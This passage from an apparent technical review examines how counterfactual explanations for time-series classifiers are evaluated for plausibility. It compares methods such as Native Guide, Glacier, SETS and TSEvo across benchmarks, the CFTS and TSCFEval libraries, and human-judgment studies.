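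This makes reconstruction error one of the better tests for fine oscillation, if the autoencoder is good. A decoder that blurs real peaks gives real heartbeats a high error too, and it may give an unnaturally smooth beat a lower one. Averaging can also hide a bad join, since an error of 0.4 at four points out of 100 adds only 0.0064 to the mean squared error.

Autocorrelation measures how strongly a series resembles a shifted copy of itself. For a slow wave with a standard deviation of 1 that completes two cycles in 100 points, the correlation between neighboring values is 0.99. Adding the zigzag lowers it to 0.92, while adding the bump where the wave crosses zero leaves it at 0.99. At a shift of two points, however, the correlation is 0.97 with or without the zigzag, because the zigzag repeats every two points.

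For a minute of ECG, longer shifts are more useful because a regular pulse correlates strongly with itself when shifted by one beat, and misplaced beats lower that correlation. Most outlier scores on short series don't test for rhythm this way.

Spectral consistency compares how much energy two series have at each frequency. This should be the most direct test for added oscillation, but correlating the two power spectra can miss it. In the slow-wave example, the correlation between the spectra before and after adding the zigzag is 0.997, because the slow wave has far more energy than the zigzag. The share of energy above a chosen frequency would be a better measure, since it rises from almost zero in the original to about 4% after the edit.

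Both measures can compare the counterfactual with either the original series or real series from the target class. Comparing with the original makes sense if the autocorrelation or spectrum being preserved is unrelated to the class. In FordA, however, the classes differ in their frequencies, so a good counterfactual has to change the spectrum, yet an unedited copy of the original would get a perfect score. Comparing with real target-class series avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the counterfactual kept the original's trend.

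None of these measures checks cause and effect between channels. *Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Höllig, 2025) proposes a separate measure of whether counterfactuals are causally coherent, along with datasets for testing it.

### Perfect scores for failed edits

Glacier's results in the test by Kostrzewa and colleagues are the clearest example of a misleading score. On GunPoint and Earthquakes, Isolation Forest rated all of Glacier's edited series plausible, although none had changed class. On Earthquakes, the soft-DTW method changed the class every time but got the lowest Isolation Forest score of the three methods.

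High scores alone can't show that a method's counterfactuals are normal members of the target class, though Kostrzewa and colleagues interpret their method's scores as a sign of this. On GunPoint, Glacier's edits scored just as well without reaching the target class.

The last column below gives the share of inputs that received a counterfactual that is both valid and normal. Where the published averages don't determine this share exactly, the column gives the lowest and highest possible values.

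| Dataset | Method | Valid | Accepted by Isolation Forest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Soft-DTW | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| GunPoint | Glacier | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GunPoint | M-CELS | 0.425 | 0.925 | 0.350–0.425 |
| Earthquakes | Soft-DTW | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| Earthquakes | Glacier | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Earthquakes | M-CELS | 0.174 | 1.000 | 0.174 |
| Coffee | Soft-DTW | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
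| Coffee | Glacier | 0.455 | 1.000 | 0.455 |
| Coffee | M-CELS | 1.000 | 0.636 | 0.636 |

On Coffee, Glacier has a much better Isolation Forest score than M-CELS, but M-CELS produced more counterfactuals that were both valid and accepted. The Coffee figures all match multiples of 1/11, so this difference is probably two series.

Calculating plausibility only for valid counterfactuals stops failed edits from raising the score, but it introduces a selection effect. A method that succeeds only on inputs near the decision boundary needs only tiny edits, which tend to look normal. If it succeeds on 30% of inputs and a detector accepts all of those results, its plausibility is 100%. A method that succeeds on every input and has 85% of its results accepted scores lower, although it gives usable explanations for 85% of inputs instead of 30%.

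Researchers should therefore report the validity rate alongside the share of valid counterfactuals that are plausible. Multiplying the two gives the share of all counterfactuals that are both valid and plausible. It also helps to compare two methods separately on the inputs for which both found valid counterfactuals, so that neither is scored on an easier set.

### Scores that a method already optimizes

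A method's score on the quantity it minimizes is weak evidence of plausibility, as with the soft-DTW method's DTW scores. The problem is most obvious when the search itself uses the outlier detector that later scores the results. *P²CE* (2026), which searches a grid of feature values for counterfactuals, runs an Isolation Forest on each valid candidate it finds and keeps only the inliers. All of its counterfactuals will therefore pass a test with that same forest, whatever they look like.

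A search can also exploit a detector's weaknesses. For example, a search that only has to satisfy an Isolation Forest can add a zigzag that stays within the normal range at every point.

The *P²CE* paper notes that LOF or an autoencoder could do the same job in the search, so a tester could search with one detector and evaluate with another, but the two should work differently. LOF and a one-class SVM both usually rely on L2 distance, so a good SVM score adds little evidence when the search has already selected for a good LOF score. A roughness measure would be a more independent check.

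### What the CFTS and TSCFEval libraries measure

Two software libraries described in 2026 papers try to standardize these tests. One is CFTS (Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series), by Schlegel and Seidl, who consider the lack of a universal measure of temporal plausibility a major obstacle to comparing papers.

CFTS groups its measures into validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility, diversity and stability. PyPI's *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Time Series Models*, the library's download page, lists five functions for plausibility, which it calls realism:

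- violations of rules that the user supplies for a domain
- similarity between the distributions of values
- preservation of temporal patterns
- preservation of autocorrelation
- similarity of the frequency spectra

This set of measures covers more kinds of artifact than an outlier detector alone. According to the page, the distribution measure compares edited series with the original data, and the autocorrelation measure checks whether autocorrelation is preserved. Both could therefore favor edits that change very little. The page also has a notice that AI tools wrote or improved parts of the code, with a request that users check it.

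TSCFEval, the tscf_eval library, also contains a rewrite of Glacier, but Zamith Santos, Andrade Lira and colleagues built it mainly for evaluation. It has 11 measures. For plausibility, it offers Isolation Forest, LOF with DTW distances, and a one-class SVM on matrix-profile features, as well as plain LOF. The default is LOF with DTW distances, which takes a lot of computation. For FordA's 3,601 training series, the program compares about 13 million pairs before it scores the first counterfactual.

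TSCFEval's *Source code for tscf_eval.evaluator.metrics.distribution* trains the detector on the whole training set it receives, not on the target class. It then returns the share of all counterfactuals that the detector accepts, without checking which ones are valid. Both choices affect the results, so Glacier's failed GunPoint edits could get a high score here too unless users filter out invalid counterfactuals themselves.

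When all series have the same length, as in most UCR datasets, the matrix-profile option compares whole series instead of short windows. It slides one series along another, and two series of equal length line up in only one position. The feature is therefore the average distance between series, after rescaling, so a short burst of jitter has little effect on it. If the package that computes matrix profiles is missing, the program prints a warning and fits the SVM to raw values, but reports the result under the same name.

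Some of the other measures also have surprising blind spots, judging by the definitions in TSCFEval's *Evaluator Module*:

- *Contiguity* is 1 if all changes form one block. The zigzag changes every point, so it gets a perfect score, just like the bump.
- *Composition* divides the average length of the changed segments by their number, and the documentation says that this favors fewer, longer edits. The zigzag gets 100 and the bump 10.
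- *Controllability* undoes random parts of the edit and counts how often the original prediction returns. After a failed edit, the original prediction is already there, so the score will usually be close to perfect.
- *Robustness* divides the distance between two counterfactuals by the distance between their originals, and lower is better. A generator that returned the same curve for every input would get the ideal score of 0.

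In "soft" mode, TSCFEval reports validity as the average rise in the target class's probability, so an edit that fails to change the predicted class can score higher than one that succeeds. With two classes, raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.45 scores 0.35 without changing the prediction, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the prediction but scores only 0.10. The documentation names "hard" as the default in one place and "soft" in others, so setting the mode explicitly is safest.

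TSCFEval can combine its measures into one weighted score, which is convenient for ranking methods. However, good scores for plausibility, proximity and controllability could partly offset edits that fail to change the classifier's prediction as intended. Requiring a minimum validity rate before any averaging would prevent that.

### Changes too small to see

Counting changed points requires a threshold for the smallest difference that matters. TSCFEval's sparsity measure ignores only differences about the size of rounding errors. In the GunPoint example by Kan and colleagues, a plain count of changed points includes all 150, although a reader sees a change at only two.

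Kan and colleagues therefore count only changes of at least 0.25% of the original's range. For a series running from −2 to 2, this threshold is 0.01. With it, about 1% of the points in the GunPoint counterfactual count as changed, which matches the plot.

But the invisible changes may be the ones that affect the prediction. To test this, Kan and colleagues reset every change below the threshold and run the classifier again. If the prediction changes, the visible changes were not enough on their own, and the plot is misleading. This test is particularly useful for gradient searches.

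### A recommended set of measures

The measures below cover the main artifacts with little overlap. Researchers should calculate all of them except validity on both valid counterfactuals and held-out real series from the target class. Results close to those of the real series are best, because a lower distance or roughness than theirs can indicate too much smoothing.

| Measure | Reason to include it |
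|---|---|
| Share of inputs that reach the intended class | Shows how many inputs got an explanation at all |
| Share that are both valid and accepted by a detector the method didn't use | Finds unusual series without rewarding failed edits |
| Summed squared differences between neighboring points | Finds fine oscillation, and smoothing if the value is too low |
| Largest step, compared with real steps at the same point | Finds spikes and bad joins that a sum can hide |
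| DTW distance to the ten nearest target-class series | Tests for the shape of the class while allowing shifts in time |
| Autocorrelation at the length of one cycle, for periodic series | Finds broken rhythm |
| L1, L∞ and the number of visibly changed points | Shows how large, how tall and how widespread the edit is |
| Prediction after resetting the invisible changes | Shows whether the visible edit really changes the class |
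| Average distance between counterfactuals for different inputs | Reveals a generator that keeps returning the same series |

Comparing steps at the same point works for aligned series such as single heartbeats. For a long recording, comparing the largest step with steps from anywhere in real recordings works better.

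## Which methods do best in side-by-side comparisons?

No method ranks first on every measure in comparisons run under the same conditions. Methods that copy from a similar real series tend to produce the most plausible counterfactuals, while numerical searches produce ones closer to the original series. The rankings change with the classifier and sometimes with the implementation of a method.

### Two studies without an overall winner

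*Counterfactual explanation bake-off* (2026), by Li, Bahri, Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi, reviews and tests methods for single-channel series. On a varied set of datasets, no method achieved validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility together. Some were better at changing the prediction, while others stayed closer to the original series or changed fewer points.

These four researchers have a stake in any such ranking because they developed CELS, SG-CF and TeRCE together, and some of them also worked on SETS, MG-CF, TimeX and Info-CELS. Their conclusion is easier to trust because it doesn't favor their own work. A ranking that put one of these methods first would have needed an independent check.

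An earlier benchmark has no such conflict, because its authors didn't enter a method of their own. Kan and colleagues released it in August 2024 and revised it that October. They ran six methods on 20 single-channel and 10 multichannel datasets, with three kinds of neural network:

- a fully convolutional network (FCN)
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no convolutions
- InceptionTime, which combines filters of several lengths

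The target was always the class with the second-highest probability. The table summarizes the single-channel results. It leaves out CoMTE, which swaps whole channels and so needs more than one.

| Method | Validity | L1 and L2 | Visible changes | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbor | Always valid | Poor | Most of the series | First with all three networks |
| Native Guide | Always valid | Second with FCN and InceptionTime | Few stretches | Second with FCN and InceptionTime |
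| SETS | Sometimes fails | Poor | Many points | Poor with FCN, better with the others |
| TSEvo | Always valid | Fairly good | Few points, many stretches | Poor with all three networks |
| Wachter-style search | Sometimes fails | Good | Few points, many stretches | Third with FCN, worse with the others |

The unedited neighbor ranks first for plausibility because it is a real training series. With the MLP, it also ranked best on L∞, the largest change at any single point, so the other methods tended to change some point by more than replacing the entire series would have.

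Kan and colleagues give an example from Chinatown, a dataset of hourly pedestrian counts in Melbourne. Native Guide replaced the counts from midnight to 4 a.m., which shows clearly that more people are out late at night on weekends. The Wachter-style search added a sharp rise at 7 p.m. that no training day contains. TSEvo changed the counts around midnight, but also all the counts from noon until late.

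SETS did well on the same day because all the series line up by the hour, so a shapelet from one day fits into another. On GunPoint, it rescaled a shapelet badly and left a gap near point 135 that is larger than any in the training data.

On the multichannel datasets, the neighbor was again the most plausible, and CoMTE also did well. SETS ranked first for L1 and L2, which Kan and colleagues think is because it could make only limited changes. But on some datasets it found only a few valid counterfactuals, and this selection effect makes scores based only on valid counterfactuals misleading.

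The bake-off supports the 2024 conclusion that no method wins overall, at least for single-channel series. It also shows that copying, despite its good results, can still cause abrupt changes when the neighbor is poorly aligned with the input.

### How much the classifier matters

The choice of network had little effect on the rankings for L1, L2, sparsity and running time. It clearly affected the rankings for validity, L∞ and plausibility, more for single-channel than for multichannel data. A test showing that a method produces plausible counterfactuals for one classifier is therefore only weak evidence that it will do so for another.

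Part of this effect may come from how Kan and colleagues measured plausibility. They calculated it from the classifier's last layer, so each new network changed both the counterfactuals and the space used to measure distance. An outlier detector that works on the raw series would have kept the measure the same across networks.

They also tested whether counterfactuals still work after retraining. They trained two FCNs from different random starting weights and made counterfactuals for the first. The table shows the percentage of valid counterfactuals that also changed the second network's prediction.

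| Method | GunPoint | PowerCons | Strawberry | Wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbor | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Native Guide | 82 | 57 | 71 | 87 |
| SETS | 88 | 67 | 64 | 99.7 |
| TSEvo | 58 | 24 | 47 | 80 |
| Wachter-style search | 56 | 7 | 31 | 68 |

Both networks were more than 90% accurate on these datasets, and the test used only inputs that both classified correctly. Even so, the second network rejected 93% of the Wachter-style counterfactuals on PowerCons. Those edits probably stopped just past the first network's decision boundary or relied on quirks that the second network didn't share.

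SETS looks better in this table than it would in use. On PowerCons, 67.2% of its valid counterfactuals transferred to the second network, but that was only 25.5% of all the inputs tested, so SETS must have found a valid counterfactual for only about 38% of the inputs. Native Guide found one for every input, and 57% of its counterfactuals transferred.

### One name, several programs

In the 2024 benchmark, Kan and colleagues found that the Wachter search usually makes abrupt changes and does poorly on L∞. But in a later test, reported in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, it had the smallest L∞ of five methods.

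The likely reason is that these are different programs. Kan and colleagues used the code from Delaney and colleagues' Native Guide study, whose Wachter-style baseline searched with Nelder–Mead, while the later test used gradient descent. Nelder–Mead with an L1-type distance tends to leave tall spikes, which raise L∞. The jagged GunPoint counterfactual in the 2024 benchmark therefore probably didn't come from a gradient search either.

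Glacier has a similar problem, because it can search either raw values or a latent space. Refoyo and Luengo handled this well in their tests of Multi-SpaCE by treating Glacier's two versions as separate methods. TSCFEval offers four variants of Native Guide, so a result from that library should name the variant.

TSCFEval could make comparisons more consistent in other ways. It includes seven methods and can hold either the dataset or the classifier fixed while the other varies. It can also select test series by the classifier's confidence, which matters because inputs near the decision boundary need only small edits to change class. For the final ranking, it can identify the methods that no other method beats on every measure and test whether differences in average rank are larger than expected by chance. Its documentation doesn't include benchmark results.

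Three of the bake-off's four authors took part in the policy-learning test, which covered 13 single-channel datasets. They entered their new method and two of their earlier ones, TimeX and Info-CELS. On many datasets, the two earlier methods changed nearly every prediction, but on some they changed fewer than 70%. This again suggests that an average over datasets can hide serious failures. The new method was more consistent across datasets, but its developers ran the test. Later tests can be less favorable, as some were for Wang and colleagues' Glacier.

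### When copying keeps the edit realistic but fails

In the 2024 benchmark, Native Guide combined perfect validity with good plausibility. In *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026) found a sharper tradeoff between the two. They used recordings from 34 healthy volunteers who wore a glove that measured 20 finger-joint angles. The volunteers performed six movements, such as opening a clothes peg or touching each fingertip with the thumb.

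Zaidi and colleagues trained a classifier for each of the 15 pairs of movements. For each class, they chose three typical recordings and used four methods to try to turn them into the other movement. The gradient-based methods could reach almost any class, but they left the data manifold to do it. The copying methods stayed on the manifold but often failed to change the class.

A copying method's validity depends on how much of the series it may replace. Native Guide avoids such failures because it can copy the entire neighbor if necessary. The glove methods replace only selected windows, so they can run out of changes before the prediction flips.

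Copying didn't guarantee smooth movement either. In one example, a method looked for replacement windows whose surroundings matched the original, but the result contained jumps that no finger joint can make and didn't change the class.

The more accurately the classifiers separated two movements, the harder it was, if anything, to change one into the other with a realistic edit. The rank correlation between accuracy and success was −0.37. With only 15 pairs, chance alone would give a correlation at least this strong about one time in six, so this pattern needs to be tested on more pairs.

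### A table of method families, checked against measurements

Schlegel and Seidl rate six families of methods in a table in their March 2026 survey. They call the table conceptual, meaning that it reflects their reading of published results rather than a new experiment.

| Family | Validity | Sparsity | Realism | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | High | Low | Low to medium | Low |
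| Evolutionary | High | High | Medium to high | High |
| Instance-based | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Latent space | High | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Segment-based | Medium to high | High | High | Medium |
| Hybrid | High | High | High | Medium to high |

The realism ratings hold up for some methods but not for whole families:

- **Optimization.** The low rating fits the Wachter search. It doesn't fit CoMTE, which the survey puts in this family because it searches for the best set of channels to swap. The soft-DTW search by Kostrzewa and colleagues also optimizes raw values, and an Isolation Forest accepted at least 92% of its counterfactuals on GunPoint, Earthquakes and Coffee.
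- **Evolutionary.** In the GenFacts test, 72% of Multi-SpaCE's counterfactuals were plausible, but only 3% of TSEvo's. A single rating can't describe both.
- **Instance-based.** Native Guide's results support the high rating. M-CELS is in the same family, and an Isolation Forest flagged 36% of its edits on Coffee.
- **Latent space.** In the policy-learning test, Glacier's outlier scores ranged from the best possible to the worst, while the learned policy's were consistently good.
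- **Segment-based.** SETS did poorly on plausibility with the FCN and on multichannel data, despite using real shapelets.
- **Hybrid.** The survey includes SPARCE here, and none of its counterfactuals were plausible in the GenFacts test.

Performance often varies more within a family of methods than between families. How a method fits new values into the original series seems to predict its performance better. Native Guide and CoMTE take values from one similar series at the same time points, and SETS rescales the shapelets it inserts. TSEvo can insert random windows from several series, and Kan and colleagues suspect this is why its results look wrong.

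The survey rates latent-space methods above instance-based ones for validity, but these ratings have similar exceptions. Glacier has failed completely on some datasets, while the original version of Native Guide guarantees a valid result by design.

### Running time

Kan and colleagues also measured how long each method took on multichannel data. The table gives the average seconds per counterfactual with the FCN, on a server with a graphics card. "Timed out" means ten counterfactuals in a row each took more than an hour.

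| Dataset | Values per series | Neighbor | CoMTE | SETS | TSEvo | Wachter-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libras | 90 | <0.01 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 98 | 3.9 |
| BasicMotions | 600 | <0.01 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 121 | 73 |
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 945 | <0.01 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 118 | 1,171 |
| Cricket | 7,182 | 0.02 | 11.5 | 28.0 | 357 | Timed out |
| Heartbeat | 24,705 | 0.22 | 22.9 | Timed out | 1,009 | Timed out |
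| EigenWorms | 107,364 | 0.34 | 68.8 | 127.6 | Timed out | Timed out |

The Wachter-style search slows down the most as series get longer. This is consistent with a Nelder–Mead search, which would have to keep 7,183 candidate series for one Cricket input. The survey's claim that optimization takes little compute is about gradient descent, so these times can't test it. But gradient searches can also be slow, as TimeX was in Sanz Rodríguez's thesis.

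TSEvo needs more than a minute even for tiny series, and the survey also rates evolutionary methods as computationally demanding. SETS is quick when there are few channels, but if changing one channel isn't enough, it tries combinations, and Heartbeat's 61 channels have about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations. Its times also exclude the search for shapelets, which it must run once per dataset.

The number of explanations matters as much as the length of the series. FreezerRegularTrain, one of the datasets in the policy-learning test, has 2,850 test series. Explaining all of them would take 95 hours at two minutes each, or about four hours at five seconds each. The policy-learning method needs milliseconds per series after training, and it had the lowest total time on this dataset.

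### How to choose a method

A sensible first step is to retrieve the nearest unlike neighbor, which takes less than a second and shows what a real series of the other class looks like. If its peaks line up with the input's, a copying method will probably work well. Otherwise, a method that allows shifts in time or generates new values is a better choice.

| Situation | Method to try first | Running time |
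|---|---|---|
| One channel, short and well-aligned series | Native Guide | Usually seconds |
| Short series, and resemblance to the target class matters most | Soft-DTW search | Grows with the square of the length |
| Long series with a local difference between classes | Multi-SpaCE | About 10,000 classifier runs per explanation |
| Vibrations or other periodic signals | IMFACT | Under half a second in its developers' test |
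| Several channels | CoMTE, or CONFETTI for smaller edits | 5 to 69 seconds for CoMTE |
| Thousands of explanations and plenty of training data | Policy learning | Long training, then milliseconds each |

With only a few dozen training series, copying is safer than training a generator because it needs just one good neighbor. The soft-DTW search needs about ten target-class series with a common shape. With thousands of training series, a generator can learn realistic variation, and the effort of training it is easier to justify if many people will use the explanations.

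The soft-DTW search needs gradients, so it can't be used on classifiers that have no usable gradient, such as decision trees, or on services that return only predictions. Native Guide in its usual form also needs access to the network's weights. CoMTE and Multi-SpaCE can work from the classifier's output probabilities, and policy learning needs only the predicted class. CELT, by Yamaguchi and colleagues, also works without gradients, including for one-class models.

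For developers who want to find flaws in a classifier, Kan and colleagues recommend the Wachter search or TSEvo, because the small edits these methods make show where the decision boundary lies and may reveal that the classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. They advise using either method only on series with few values, and checking whether changes too small to see caused the new prediction.

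## What do people judge to be realistic?

Few researchers have shown counterfactual time series to people, and those who did mostly asked about something other than realism. A cardiologist can judge whether an edited heartbeat looks like a recording from a real patient, but a developer may want to know what it reveals about the classifier, and a patient may want to know what to do differently. Even a perfectly realistic infarction beat may explain little about the classifier, and a patient cannot act on it directly because people cannot change their ECGs at will.

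### Five evaluators and a diagonal swipe

The most relevant study is in the GenFacts paper. Seifi and colleagues recorded extra radar gestures that fell between two classes, such as a swipe up and to the right. If a user means to swipe right but drifts upward, the classifier may label the gesture a swipe up. A helpful counterfactual would show the same movement with less upward drift.

Five evaluators labelled a counterfactual for these diagonal swipes "interpretable" if it clearly corrected the fault and showed how to move instead. The table compares their labels with the share of counterfactuals that passed the paper's outlier test.

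| Method | Interpretable, according to people | Plausible, according to the outlier test |
|---|---|---|
| GenFacts | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| CoMTE | 38.6% | 68.8% |
| SPARCE | 9.7% | 0% |
| Multi-SpaCE | 5.5% | 71.9% |
| TSEvo | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| CFProto | 2.1% | 0% |

Multi-SpaCE did well on the outlier test but very badly with human evaluators. Seifi and colleagues think that methods which copy pieces or change few values produce fragmented movements that people can't read. The outlier test could easily have missed this fragmentation because it used summary statistics. The evaluators were also answering a different question, which was whether the example showed how to correct the movement. A swipe that still looks diagonal after a small edit may be entirely realistic without showing that.

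That question favors GenFacts because its search starts from an average of target-class gestures and tends to return something like a textbook swipe. An unedited recording of a good swipe would probably have scored well too. The study didn't include any unedited recordings, so we don't know how often the evaluators would have accepted a real gesture.

The paper also doesn't report the evaluators' expertise, how many counterfactuals they saw, whether they knew which method had made each one, or how often they agreed. Five of the six scores are consistent with 145 judgments per method, for example from five people each rating 29 counterfactuals. But GenFacts's score would then be 90.3%, not the reported 90.4%, so 145 is only a guess.

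The evaluators didn't rate the paper's other dataset, handwritten letters recorded as pen movements. Seifi and colleagues used it for illustration, with an "h" that the classifier had mistaken for a "w". Not having the letters rated seems like a missed opportunity, since anyone who can read can tell whether a letter looks handwritten, while few people know what a radar recording of a swipe should look like.

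### A claim of human evaluation that doesn't check out

In their survey, Schlegel and Seidl write that Glacier and Time-CF give markedly more realistic counterfactuals, "as confirmed by both quantitative metrics and human evaluation". But the Time-CF paper, by Huang and colleagues, contains no human evaluation, only four measures computed on four UCR datasets. Its outlier scores are also selective, because Huang and colleagues kept only the counterfactuals with the lowest outlier rates.

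There is no sign of a human study for Glacier either. Wang and colleagues report proximity, compactness and validity on 40 datasets in the abstract of their journal article. The documentation of their code adds two tests of Glacier's settings and two plotted examples, one with heartbeats and one with engine signals. Neither mentions human judges, though a study that confirmed Glacier's realism would probably have been mentioned.

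Elsewhere in the same survey, Schlegel and Seidl write that most research has focused on algorithms rather than human factors. They call for user studies on whether counterfactuals improve people's decisions and their trust in a model. This describes the field more accurately than the sentence about Glacier and Time-CF.

Delaney (2024), who led the work on Native Guide, likewise concluded in a doctoral thesis that progress depends on user-centered evaluation. Some researchers use written rules in place of expert judges. In a thesis on medical time series, Meyer reports that counterfactuals for one diabetes dataset met clinical constraints 78% of the time and changed the inputs by only 1.5% on average, but notes that healthcare experts still need to review the results.

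### Sixty-five volunteers try to predict a classifier

The largest of these studies tested understanding. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, recruited 65 unpaid volunteers, all informatics researchers or students in a university informatics course. They assigned the volunteers at random to three groups:

- One group saw six typical real series, three from each class.
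- Another saw the same series, each with a counterfactual made by Native Guide.
- The last group could also edit the series and watch the classifier's prediction change.

Each volunteer then saw ten real series per dataset and guessed the classifier's label for each. The table gives the share of correct guesses. Two datasets come from the UCR archive, and the third contains the daily power demand of an electric-car charging station, labelled as weekday or weekend.

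| What the group saw | ItalyPowerDemand | Chinatown | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real series only | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| With counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| With counterfactuals and editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

The volunteers who saw only real series did best overall, and the study gives no sign that counterfactuals helped. It doesn't show that they do harm either, because the groups were small (two had 16 or 17 people per dataset) and individual scores varied widely.

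Håvardstun and colleagues offer several explanations. Non-experts may not know how to use the extra information. People who can edit a series may also find exceptions to a rule that usually works, drop it and do worse. All three groups also spent about 16 minutes in total, although people experimenting with a classifier should need longer than people only looking at examples.

The car-charging classifier was a poor one to explain because it was right only 57% of the time, while always answering "weekday" would be right about 74% of the time. A volunteer who correctly recognized weekends would often have predicted its answer wrongly. Chinatown was easier, and some volunteers found a simple rule based on whether the curve starts with a sharp dip. But about 71% of Chinatown's days are weekdays, which makes the 79% less impressive.

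The test series were all real, so the volunteers never had to judge whether a counterfactual was realistic. An unrealistic counterfactual might even have helped them if it exaggerated the feature the classifier uses.

### Edits that a person could carry out

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) argue that a counterfactual meant as advice should describe an action and everything that follows from it.

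Chukwu and colleagues give the example of an app for people with type 2 diabetes. A counterfactual might lower the 2 p.m. glucose reading but leave the 1 p.m. and 3 p.m. readings unchanged. Nobody can make that change, but a person can eat fewer carbohydrates at lunch, which would change the readings for the next few hours. The researchers therefore suggest changing the series at one point, modelling the effect on everything after it, and only then running the classifier.

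An ordinary search looks for the smallest edit δ for which the classifier gives x + δ a different class. A search for advice instead chooses an action a from the set A(x) of things this person could do, such as walking more, and minimizes the effort of the action rather than the size of the edit. One smaller meal can change dozens of readings, so an easy action may produce a large edit. A tiny edit may correspond to no action the person could take, since people can't directly adjust their own ECG.

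People also follow advice imperfectly. To see how much this might matter, Chukwu and colleagues added random noise to counterfactuals from Native Guide, CoMTE, TSEvo and AB-CF. On ECG200, noise with 0.4 times the standard deviation of the series left fewer than 40% of the Native Guide and TSEvo counterfactuals valid. The classifier was still right more than 65% of the time on the original heartbeats used with those two methods, even with three times as much noise. CoMTE's counterfactuals held up better, though still worse than the originals. CoMTE swaps channels, and ECG200 has only one, so each swap there replaces the whole heartbeat with a real one.

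The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the argument does. Most counterfactual searches stop soon after crossing the decision boundary, so their results should be more fragile than ordinary heartbeats. The noise was also large, at 0.4 standard deviations per point. Native Guide's edits on ECG200 averaged about 0.3 in the test by Jutte and colleagues. Independent noise at every point also resembles measurement error from a bad electrode more than the effect of eating slightly too much at lunch. A better test would vary the action itself, for example by assuming that someone makes only 70% of the recommended cut in carbohydrates.

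The main practical obstacle is that modelling an action's effects requires causal knowledge, which is often missing. Chukwu and colleagues acknowledge this and mention simpler substitutes, such as marking which channels a search may change. They also question whether counterfactuals are the right way to give advice, since plain lists of reasons may sometimes work about as well.

I find the argument convincing for counterfactuals meant as advice, but it shouldn't become a standard for all counterfactuals. A developer looking for a flaw in an ECG classifier doesn't need an edit that a patient could carry out, and Chukwu and colleagues agree that debugging has different requirements.

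Researchers could easily test whether people can act on a counterfactual for a radar gesture by showing it to users, asking them to repeat the swipe, and counting how often the classifier now recognizes the gesture. The GenFacts evaluators judged whether the correction was clear, but nobody reports having tried the correction.

### Letting the user make the edit

Another approach lets users make the counterfactual themselves, so they decide what looks realistic. In the Bergen tool that Håvardstun and colleagues tested, the user drags individual time points up or down. A bar shows the classifier's confidence, the curve changes color when the predicted class changes, and a new Native Guide counterfactual appears after each edit.

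Dragging one point at a time easily creates an unrealistic spike. The user has to notice it and move the neighboring points too. Someone who knows how a city's foot traffic changes over a day can probably do that for Chinatown, but most people couldn't tell whether their changes to a heartbeat had made it more or less realistic.

One way to avoid this problem is to use the 2024 tool by Schlegel and colleagues, which shows each series as a dot on a two-dimensional map. Similar series lie close together, and the background color shows which class the classifier predicts at each location. When a user drags a dot into an area of a different color, the tool generates a complete series for the new location. The user can then adjust individual points in that series while seeing the original curve in the background. Two more maps arrange the same series by the network's internal activations and by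 how much each input value contributed to the prediction.

A dot near the edge of the map, far from real series, probably represents an unrealistic curve, so users can treat a dot's position as a rough guide to plausibility. However, the map is made with UMAP, which involves randomness, so the layout can differ between runs. Moving dots on the activation map to create series of a rare class also often produced series that the classifier assigned to a different class.

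The abstract claims significant improvements in "interpretability and user understanding", but the paper describes two tasks carried out on ECG5000, with no participants. The only measured result for interactive editing is therefore from Bergen, where the group that could edit got the lowest overall score. Cardiologists or engineers might well do better than informatics students, but nobody seems to have tested this.

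### How to test realism

The most direct test would be to mix real and generated series and ask experts which are which. Han and colleagues ran a similar test when they asked two clinical specialists to tell adversarially altered ECGs from their originals. But those edits were meant to go unnoticed, and seeing both versions side by side makes a change easier to spot. For counterfactuals, it would be better to show one curve at a time.

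A sound test could work like this:

1. Choose a dataset with known units and sampling rate, which rules out ECG200.
2. Collect valid counterfactuals from several methods for the same inputs, and an equal number of real target-class series that none of the methods used.
3. Add a few deliberately spoiled series, for example with a zigzag, to check that the experts can recognize an artifact.
4. Plot everything in the same way and in random order, without naming the method or showing the original.
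5. Ask two questions about each curve: is it a real recording, and which class does it belong to?

The class question matters because an edit can look real without resembling its new class, as Han and colleagues' smooth edits often did.

If half the curves are real, an expert who guesses will be right about 50% of the time. With 20 curves, that expert will score between 30% and 70% about 95% of the time, so a score near 50% is weak evidence of guessing. The range is 40% to 60% with 100 curves and about 45% to 55% with 400. It therefore takes a large study to show that experts can't tell counterfactuals from real series, though a small one can show that the counterfactuals look fake.

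As with an outlier detector, the results should include how often the experts accepted real series. If they accepted only 55%, they were probably too suspicious, or the plots were too hard to read.

Agreement between experts also matters, and a common measure of it is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two cardiologists each call half the curves real, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

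Kappa helps explain a score near 50%. If kappa is close to 0, the experts are probably guessing. If it is high, they are using the same cue, but one that doesn't separate real curves from generated ones. For instance, they may be rejecting every noisy recording, including the real ones. Asking them to mark the part of the curve that looked suspicious would show whether they had noticed a bad join, an unlikely rhythm or just an unusual patient.

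## Does a realistic edit still explain the classifier?

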